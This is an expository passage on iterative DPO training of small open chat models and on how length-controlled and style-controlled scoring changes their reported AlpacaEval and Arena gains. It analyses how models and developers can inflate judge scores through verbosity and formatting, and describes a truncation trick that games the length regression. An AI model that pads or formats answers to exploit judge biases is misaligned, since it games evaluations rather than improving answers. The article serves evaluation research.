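# How open iterative DPO models fared under length-controlled and independent chat evaluation

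## The models, the training loop and the four chat tests

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which is treated as better than the other. Iterative DPO repeats this in rounds. After each round, the newly trained model generates new answers, and a second model ranks them to create the pairs for the next round. In the first half of 2024, several research groups applied iterative DPO to open chat models (those whose weights anyone can download) with only seven or eight billion parameters. The resulting models scored near or above much larger systems on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers.

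It is hard to tell how much those scores reflect better answers, because in both the training and the test, a model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A chat model can therefore score higher by learning to write what such judges tend to prefer, which is only partly a matter of usefulness.

### Preference pairs, reward models and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Researchers collect pairs because people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow*.

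A reward model turns such choices into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt doesn't change these chances. Some reward models, including PairRM, which two of the teams below used, compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately.

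The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the chat model to write high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the chat model close to a frozen reference model, usually the model from which training began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The best possible solution to the penalized problem then has a known form:

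$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)]$. The troublesome sum depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, so it cancels. What remains contains only the probabilities of the two models. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the number of times as likely an answer is under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, as under the reference model. The DPO loss is then:

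$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first term grows as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. The second term does the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a probability that the model ranks the pair correctly, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss has no separate penalty term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the reference model, here the denominator of $\rho$, already imposes the constraint.

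A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference before the loss flattens out. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the loss on that pair falls only to about 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Dong and colleagues used.

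Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall because the rejected answer has become much less likely, even if the preferred answer is no more likely than before.

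### One round of iterative DPO

In its original form, DPO trains once on a fixed collection of answer pairs, which often come from other models. Dong and colleagues explain that as training proceeds, the model drifts away from the kind of answers in the collection, so the pairs carry less and less information about what it now writes. This drift can be very large. In an earlier Anthropic project they cite, the trained model's answers were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times as likely under that model as under the starting model.

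Iterative DPO deals with this by drawing new pairs from the model as it changes. The plainest version is the one that Snorkel AI, a company that adapts language models for businesses, set out in the model card for Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO:

1. Take 20,000 prompts and have the current model write five different answers to each.
2. Rank the five answers with the reward model.
3. Keep the top answer as the preferred one and the bottom answer as the rejected one, and train on these pairs with the DPO loss.
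4. Start again from the updated model, for three rounds in total.

PairRM compares answers two at a time, so the ranking in step 2 needs a rule for combining the comparisons. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) copied much of Snorkel's setup in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They score each answer by its average margin against all five answers in the group.

The reward model makes all the judgements inside this loop, without a person or GPT-4. Outside judgements enter only through its earlier training, so the reward model determines how the chat model changes. If it slightly favours long or heavily formatted answers, that bias affects the pairs in round one, and in round two it is applied again to answers that already show its effect. Snorkel AI's model card credits a paper on a similar procedure, published the same month, January 2024, by researchers at Meta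 and New York University, in which the chat model ranks its own answers.

The other teams varied the loop in ways that affect how far a model can move from its starting point. Dong and colleagues sample half the answers at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied, and half at a lower one. They give the number of answers per prompt as eight when describing the method and sixteen when describing the data. They also keep pairs from earlier rounds in the training set, and they use the model from before round one as the reference throughout, so the loss always measures distance from that original model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, draw just two answers per prompt and replace the reference model after every round with the latest checkpoint. This resets the distance to zero each time, so nothing in the loss ties the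 model in round three to the original.

### The models

Each row below gives the training recipe for one model, except that the two SPPO models share a row. The "starting model" is the chat model used to begin the first round, and it is a sensible baseline for measuring gains.

| Model | Starting model | Source of prompts | Reward model | Rounds | First published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | UltraFeedback | PairRM | 3 | January 2024 |
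| SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R | The team's own fine-tune of LLaMA-3-8B | 60,000 prompts from six open datasets, UltraFeedback among them | The team's own, built on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 3 | May 2024 |
| Storm-7B | openchat-3.5-0106 | Nectar | Starling-RM-34B | 3 | June 2024 |
| SPPO (two models) | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2; Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | PairRM | 3 | May 2024 |

UltraFeedback and Nectar are public collections of chat prompts with ranked answers from various models. The Snorkel and SPPO teams used only the prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the chat models it helps train. Starling-RM-34B, another reward model, has 34 billion, several times as many as Storm-7B.

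The starting models also differ, which affects how to interpret a gain. Dong and colleagues at Salesforce and the University of Illinois wanted a recipe that others could reproduce from open data, so they took Meta's raw LLaMA-3-8B, which had not been trained to chat, and fine-tuned it on public instruction datasets. Their first round therefore starts from a fairly weak chat model. The Llama 3 version of SPPO starts instead from Meta's own chat model, which had already been through full preference training and had less room to improve.

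Anyone who tests the public checkpoint *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final* is testing a somewhat different model from the SFR model behind the report's main scores. Its model card describes it as unofficial and as closer to the report's "concise" version, which comes from a run with a length penalty, a term that counts against longer answers.

Storm-7B departs from the standard loop in its first round, when Liu and colleagues trained on the two top-ranked answers already in Nectar for each prompt instead of generating new ones. They began sampling from the model in round two, when they also added a length penalty to the loss. Before training, they searched Nectar for prompts that overlap with AlpacaEval 2.0 and removed them.

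The SPPO models, whose name stands for self-play preference optimization, follow the same cycle of sampling, ranking and training but use a different loss. Write $a$ for the first term inside the brackets of the DPO loss (the preferred answer) and $b$ for the second (the rejected one). For a single clear-cut pair, DPO minimizes $-\log \sigma(a-b)$, while SPPO minimizes

$$\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(b + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

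This gives each answer its own target, so training has to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, not just widen the gap between them. In their runs, Wu and colleagues replace the fixed targets with PairRM's estimate of how often each answer would beat the model's other answers to the same prompt. The Mistral version shares its starting model, prompts and reward model with Snorkel's, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the loss.

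Most of the useful comparisons are with models that the same teams trained for the purpose. Dong and colleagues trained a single-round DPO model from the same starting model, but used Nectar's pairs instead of their own. Wu and colleagues reran iterative DPO under the settings they used for SPPO. Liu and colleagues trained versions of their model with only one round, and with three rounds but no length penalty.

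### The four chat tests

All the tests below ask open questions that have no answer key, so each needs someone or something to judge the answers.

| Test | Prompts | Source of prompts | Baseline answers | Judge | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | Instructions typical of users of a public chat demo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, 0 to 100% |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Chatbot Arena, after filtering | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, 0 to 100% |
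| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Written by hand | None | GPT-4 | Score, 1 to 10 |
| Chatbot Arena | No fixed set | Visitors to the website | None; the opponent is another live model | The same visitors | Rating |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge model is given an instruction and two answers in random order, one from the tested model and one from the baseline. It returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 instructions, as a percentage. A model that matched the baseline exactly would score 50%, and swapping the two would turn a score of 30% into 70%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the test was first used to develop one model, Alpaca, and that its makers did not correct for the judge's preferences on length and style because people in their data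 had similar ones. Its later use as a public leaderboard showed that developers could exploit those preferences far more than they probably could have with human judges. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

The headline claims for the small models all come from this test. Snorkel AI reported a score of 30.22, third on the leaderboard at the time. Dong and colleagues reported 31.3% for their main model. Liu and colleagues reported 50.5% for Storm-7B and presented it as the first time an open model had matched GPT-4 Turbo, which generated the baseline answers. Wu and colleagues reported 28.53% for SPPO on Mistral and 38.77% on Llama 3. Snorkel's score is not directly comparable with the others because it is a raw win rate from before the length-controlled (LC) version existed,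 while the others are LC win rates. Dong and colleagues add that such scores depend heavily on the configuration of the GPT-4 judge.

Arena-Hard uses the same head-to-head design with harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for domain knowledge. Li and colleagues then dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics that averaged below five, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. They acknowledge that the benchmark leans toward technical problem-solving.

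The judging is also more elaborate than in AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge model first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale that separates a narrow win from a clear one. It judges each prompt twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judge models tend to favour whichever answer comes first. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate with a confidence interval. By default, however, the test does not correct for length.

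MT-Bench, the oldest of the automatic tests, scores each model on its own instead of comparing its answers with a baseline. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, math, coding and roleplay. Every question has a follow-up. For example, a model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each turn separately, and the final score is the average of the 160 grades. Without a baseline, the judge can miss small differences between two models, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute grades may shift when the judge model changes. Liu and colleagues graded Storm-7B with GPT-4 Turbo instead of the original GPT-4, so their MT-Bench scores are comparable with one another but not with those of the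 other teams.

The case for using GPT-4 as a judge also rests on work by Zheng and colleagues, who collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with people was close to 100% when the models being compared differed greatly in strength, but only about 70% when the models were closely matched. A chat model and its successor from the next training round are often closely matched, so GPT-4 is least reliable on the comparisons that matter here.

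Chatbot Arena uses human judges. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models side by side, and may continue the conversation before voting for one model, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) stresses that the site, not the visitor, chooses the models and that it reveals their names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turn the votes into ratings by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula again, with one number per model instead of one per answer. The difference between two models' numbers gives the chance that a visitor prefers the first. The site pairs models of similar strength more often because those contests are the most uncertain, and the fit corrects for the uneven sampling.

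By January 2024 the Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 models, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above three million. Voting on that scale is too slow and costly to check a model after every training round, so developers use the automatic tests as stand-ins, each of which costs 10 to 20 dollars to run. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard", but caution that internet users may also attend more to the surface of an answer than to its accuracy.

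### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a model scores 15% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before iterative DPO and 30% after it. The answers may have become better, meaning a careful reader would find them more correct or more useful. Any of three other explanations could also account for some or all of the rise.

The answers may simply have become longer. Snorkel AI wrote in its model's card that the GPT-4 judge is biased toward longer responses, that PairRM may share this bias, and that this may have contributed to the model's rank.

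The models may also have trained on some of the test prompts, or close paraphrases of them, because both the training sets and the tests draw on public collections of typical chatbot prompts. That training would give a model an advantage on those prompts that it wouldn't have on others. Liu and colleagues considered the risk serious enough to filter for it, at least for AlpacaEval 2.0.

Finally, the reward model that guided the training may give high scores to the same features as the judge model that grades the result, whether or not readers like those features. Dong and colleagues warn more generally that small models may overfit the benchmarks, so a model can score high while its real ability is still limited.

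These explanations apply to the tests in different degrees. Chatbot Arena uses new prompts from its visitors and has no judge model, but people can also favour long answers. Arena-Hard uses different prompts and baseline answers from AlpacaEval 2.0, but its judge is also from the GPT-4 family. MT-Bench has no baseline answers. A gain in answer quality should show up on all the tests, while a gain that comes from one test's prompts or judge should shrink on the others. Length is the easiest explanation to check, because it only requires a second calculation on the answers and verdicts that AlpacaEval 2.0 already has.

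## Scoring the same answers with length held equal

A regression has to estimate the length-controlled (LC) win rate, because each model gives only one answer per instruction, at one length. The estimate of how the judge model would have decided at equal length is only as accurate as the regression's model of how length affects those decisions.

### The formula

Dubois and colleagues explain each verdict by three things: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline answer, and how hard the instruction is. For a tested model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model is

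$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula. Everything inside the brackets is in log-odds, so zero means the two answers are equally likely to win, and a negative number means the baseline answer is more likely to win.

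The model term is the difference in overall strength. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how strongly the tested model's chances of winning depend on that difficulty. For example, GPT-4 Turbo may be much better at coding tasks than at others. Accounting for this makes the other estimates more precise.

In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across the instructions. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline answer gets 76% of the maximum effect, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 96%. Beyond that point, extra length hardly changes the prediction because the tanh function levels off. Dubois and colleagues estimate the size of the maximum effect, $\phi_m$, separately for each model.

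After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −1.0, and the answer is long enough for the length term to add 0.3. The predicted win rate is $\sigma(-0.7)$, or 33.2%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-1.0)$, or 26.9%. An earlier version of the same model has the same sum of −1.0 but writes shorter answers than the baseline, so its length term is −0.3 and its raw win rate is $\sigma(-1.3)$, or 21.4%. From the earlier version to the later one, the raw score rises by almost 12 points, while the LC score stays at 26.9%.

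A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulty values $\gamma_x$, which are then held fixed. A separate regression for each model then estimates its three remaining parameters from its own 805 verdicts. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change any older score. LC scores use the same scale as raw win rates, so a model that exactly matches the baseline scores 50%.

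Controlling for length opens a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except where the model does well at about the baseline's length. Nearly all the losses would then come from very short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4. The doctored answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the plain version of the formula gave them 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on $\phi_m$, which makes the fit explain bad results through the model term first, lowered this to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of honest entries.

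### How well it works

To test the LC score, Dubois and colleagues prompted the same models to give either very concise or very detailed answers. GPT-4 Preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the baseline answers, so it scores 50% under its normal prompt. Its raw score fell to 22.9% with the concise prompt and rose to 64.3% with the detailed one, while its LC score stayed between 41.9% and 51.6%.

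Length control removed less of the effect of verbosity for some weaker models. Claude 2.1's raw scores ran from 9.2% to 24.4%, a spread of 15 points, and its LC scores ran from 18.2% to 30.3%, a spread of 12. For Mixtral, an open model, the spread almost disappeared. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out things a reader wants. Still, a change in verbosity alone could produce an LC gain of several points, and the small DPO models mostly score in the same range as Claude 2.1.

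Developers had also suggested two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline answer with its win rate where its answer is shorter. This is a problem when one group is small. If a model writes the longer answer on 780 of the 805 instructions, the other 25 determine half its score. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw score by a function of the average difference in length. This works fairly well, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate.

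| Measure | Points gained by cutting answers short | Variation between terse, normal and wordy prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced win rate | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized win rate | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| LC win rate | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

The correlation in the table measures how closely AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena agree in ranking the 38 models that appear in both. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is the most widely quoted argument for the LC win rate, although with only 38 models the evidence for a real difference is moderate (p = 0.07).

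Even a correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence that a measure can track gains within one training run. LC scores on the leaderboard range from about 2% to 50%, so getting the broad order right is enough for a high correlation. If a measure ranked the 38 models correctly except for swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on, it would get all 19 of those pairs wrong and still have a correlation of 0.996. Successive versions of one chat model are likely to be neighbours in the ranking. They may also differ more in length than in quality, especially if the reward model favours long answers, and the length adjustment matters most in that case.

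### Raw and length-controlled gains of the released models

Wu and colleagues report both scores for Snorkel's model, the two SPPO models and their starting models, and Liu and colleagues do the same for Storm-7B. Each cell below gives the starting model's value first, then the trained model's. Lengths are average characters per answer, and the baseline answers average 2,049. The SFR model is missing because its headline score is an LC win rate only.

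| Trained model | Answer length | Raw win rate, % | LC win rate, % | Raw gain | LC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 1,676 → 2,736 | 14.7 → 30.2 | 17.1 → 26.4 | 15.5 | 9.3 |
| SPPO on Mistral | 1,676 → 2,163 | 14.7 → 31.0 | 17.1 → 28.5 | 16.3 | 11.4 |
| SPPO on Llama 3 | 1,899 → 2,066 | 22.6 → 39.9 | 22.9 → 38.8 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| Storm-7B | 1,376 → 2,045 | 12.4 → 50.3 | 17.7 → 50.5 | 37.9 | 32.8 |

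Controlling for length reduces Snorkel's gain over its starting model by 6.2 points, from 15.5 to 9.3. The trained model accounts for 3.8 of those points, because it writes longer answers than the baseline and the regression removes that advantage. The other 2.4 come from the starting model, which writes shorter answers than the baseline and scores higher once length is held equal.

Length control reduces Storm-7B's gain by about 5 points because it raises the score of the starting model, openchat-3.5-0106, from 12.4% to 17.7%. The starting model's answers were much shorter than the baseline answers, while Storm-7B's are almost exactly as long, so its raw and LC scores are nearly the same. The gain is still by far the largest in the table, but Liu and colleagues needed a length penalty to achieve it, since answers grew to about 5,600 characters in a run without one.

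At equal length, Llama-3-SPPO keeps 92% of its raw gain, the highest share of the four, and its answers grew by only 9%. Mistral-SPPO keeps 70% and Snorkel's model 60%. These two models were trained with nearly the same recipe, and their raw scores are less than a point apart. But the answers from Snorkel's model are 570 characters longer, and it scores 2 points lower than Mistral-SPPO when length is held equal.

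Differences of about one point between raw and LC scores don't mean much by themselves. Llama-3-SPPO loses 1.1 points although its average answer is only 17 characters longer than the baseline's. The regression compares lengths for each instruction and caps the effect of large differences, so a few very short answers can bring the average length close to the baseline's without offsetting the effect of many slightly long answers on the score.

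Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the gain remaining after length control isn't just an effect of length that the control missed. They had Snorkel's starting model write 16 answers to each instruction and submitted the one that PairRM ranked highest, a procedure called best-of-16. The chosen answers were shorter than the model's usual ones, at 1,529 characters against 1,676, yet the LC win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. That is more than half of Snorkel's LC gain, achieved without further training of the model. PairRM was evidently selecting for something besides length that GPT-4 also rates highly, though readers may not value it.

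Length control has an even larger effect on comparisons with big commercial models, which often write shorter answers. On raw win rate, Llama-3-SPPO leads Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, 39.9% to 29.1%. On LC win rate, it trails, 38.8% to 40.5%. Length control also reversed most of the small models' apparent wins over much larger ones in early 2024, but Storm-7B stayed ahead of Claude 3 Opus with an LC win rate of 50.5%.

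### Snorkel's fall on the leaderboard

Snorkel AI could lose a high rank if scores were adjusted for length. Its best-of-16 entry scored 34.9% in January 2024, second only to GPT-4 Turbo, and kept its rank for more than a month. In *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024), the engineer Hoang Tran recalls that the team was concerned about length bias and opened a GitHub issue asking the leaderboard's maintainers to make this adjustment.

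Controlling for length lowered the score of Snorkel's entry from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues show it dropping eight places on the March 2024 leaderboard, as did two other entries with PairRM in their names. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places as its score increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. This put it slightly ahead of Snorkel's entry, which had more than double its raw score.

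By April, Snorkel's entry was in 12th place. Snorkel AI attributes some of the fall to newer and better models but more of it to the new scoring. The 34.9% and 30.0% figures are for best-of-16, which generates 16 answers to every prompt and ranks them. The model on its own fell from 30.2% to 26.4%.

### When longer answers say more

People also tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval's documentation describes about 650 comparisons, each judged by four crowd workers. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the workers chose the longer one 64% of the time, and the GPT-4 judge in the first version of the test chose it 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the workers' majority verdict in 62.2% of cases, almost as often as a single worker agreed with the others (65.7%).

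Removing the effect of length makes the score fairer if the extra text is padding, but if that text supplies a missing step or a useful example, the adjustment removes credit for something that made the answer better. The AlpacaEval team suspects that its crowd workers paid too much attention to style and too little to facts, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of the workers' preference was justified.

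In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality of an answer into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much content the text carries given the prompt.

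They then altered GPT-4's answers in controlled ways. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below the original's 50%. Illogical or biased answers with about as much information as the originals also did much worse. Win rates rose when the team asked for more detail and fell when it asked for concise answers. So the judge rewards the additional material that longer answers usually contain, rather than length itself. These tests support the idea that both components matter, but not the stronger assumption that quality is their sum.

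Hu and colleagues also propose a different way to hold length equal. Their test, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of baseline answers, which GPT-4 wrote to fit ranges of 0–200 words, 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each tested answer with a baseline answer from the same range. This controls length before judging, so the verdicts need no regression to correct them afterwards. However, a length requirement can make a baseline answer worse, and so easier to beat, for instance if GPT-4 has to pad a simple reply to 900 words.

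The team checked the method with 25 people who work in technology and know language models. Five people judged each part of the answer set. The table shows three kinds of GPT-4 answers. For the last kind, GPT-4 was prompted for rich detail, relevance and logic.

| GPT-4's answers | LC win rate, % | GPT-4 judge, matched length, % | People, matched length, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
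| Detailed | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

With matched lengths, GPT-4 and the human judges agree to within about a point. Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate is unreliable, partly because it also differs sharply from human verdicts on the unmatched answers. That second comparison isn't quite fair, because the judges were free to reward length and the LC win rate is supposed to remove its effect. Human verdicts at matched length are a better standard. Compared with them, the LC win rate is still almost 6 points too high for concise answers and more than 9 points too low for the most elaborate ones, so in this example the regression removed some real differences along with the length bias.

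AdapAlpaca can also test gains from DPO. Hu and colleagues scored Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, before and after one round of DPO. DPO made the answers about 40% longer.

| Size of Tülu 2 | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain at matched length | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 3.2 | 68% |
| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 | 84% |

These shares fall within the 60% to 92% that the LC regression gives for the iterative models. The models and the number of rounds differ, so the shares don't directly confirm Snorkel's figure or Storm's, but they do show that most of a DPO gain also survives under a method that uses no regression. Part of the correction again comes from the starting models. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 3.6% before DPO on AlpacaEval but 5.8% on AdapAlpaca, because its short answers are no longer compared with GPT-4's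 long ones.

### Style control

The LC win rate does not correct for formatting. A model can raise its score by learning to add headings and bullet points, even if its answers get no longer. AlpacaEval's crowd workers preferred an answer with a list to one without in 61% of cases, and its first GPT-4 judge did so in 69%.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extends the regression idea to formatting in Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS, a research group, ran at the time. Style control adds four terms to the Arena's rating formula, one each for length, headings, bold text and lists. With $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ as the ratings of the two models, the formula becomes:

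$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, divided by their total and then normalized. An extra 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore matter a great deal between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but very little between answers of 500 and 520. AlpacaEval's formula would treat those two differences alike. All models in the Arena also share four coefficients $\gamma_k$, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model.

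Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would win about 56% of the votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the analysis, and length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Other rankings have adopted similar controls. The ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts human votes for length, formatting and loading time.

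Dubois and colleagues found a 0.98 correlation between the LC win rate and Arena ratings that had no style control, even though Arena voters evidently reward length themselves. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts still brought the rankings closer together, most likely because GPT-4 rewarded length more than the voters did, so removing the effect entirely came closer to their behaviour than leaving it in.

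### Why the share due to length is an estimate

The ratio of Snorkel's two gains implies that length accounts for 40% of its improvement, a figure that depends on several choices in the regression, starting with which other features it includes. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, and it fell to 0.031 once length was added. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that includes only one of these features attributes some of the other's effect to it.

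The same happens with quality, which no regression can include directly. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate. If this happens mostly on the instructions where the model does well, the regression attributes some of the improvement in accuracy to length, and the LC gain comes out too small. The opposite error can occur when a model rambles because it has no good answer. Its longest answers will often lose, so the regression underestimates the benefit of length and leaves too much of the length bonus in the LC score. LMSYS planned randomized trials to separate these effects, since votes on naturally occurring answers can't.

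Controlling for length is also difficult when a model almost always writes longer answers than the baseline. If none of its answers are near the baseline's length, its performance at that length has to be extrapolated from much longer answers. The statistical requirement that the data contain both long and short answers from each model is called *positivity*, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it. In that paper's experiments, one model's answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters, and its LC win rate looked suspiciously high compared with its results on MixEval-Hard, which checks answers against known solutions.

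Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's answers at five different lengths against the usual baseline answers, which average 364 words.

| Word range | Average words | Raw win rate, % | LC win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Up to 800 words, the LC score rises by only 10 points while the raw score rises by 50, which is what length control should achieve. At the longest setting, the raw score falls by 4 points and the LC score by 18. The answers may well have become worse, since GPT-4 had to pad them to reach that length. But hardly any of them can have been close to the baseline's length, so the drop in the LC score may also be an extrapolation error. Snorkel's answers are a much milder case. They average about a third longer than the baseline,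 which puts them somewhere between the second and third rows.

Two methods of controlling for length can give very different results, even with the same judge and the same answers. Hu and colleagues' prompt for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's raw win rate from 50.0% to 70.2%, a larger gain than Snorkel's three rounds of training produced. The LC win rate was 49.4%, which attributes all of that gain to length. At matched length, GPT-4 still scored 57.8%. If its ordinary answers would also score about 50% at matched length, roughly two-fifths of the gain came from something other than length.

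## Training runs that varied length or the number of rounds

A regression can adjust for length only after a model has written its answers. Several teams tested the effect of length more directly by training the same model with and without a length limit, or by scoring it after every training round.

### How answers get longer

A reward model with even a slight preference for length can make a chat model verbose. Dong and colleagues measured this preference in two reward models. For each of 2,000 prompts, they had their starting model write several answers and correlated the answers' rewards with their lengths. The average correlation was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier open reward model, and 0.06 for their own. They think theirs is less biased partly because some of its extra training data contains preferred answers shorter than the rejected ones.

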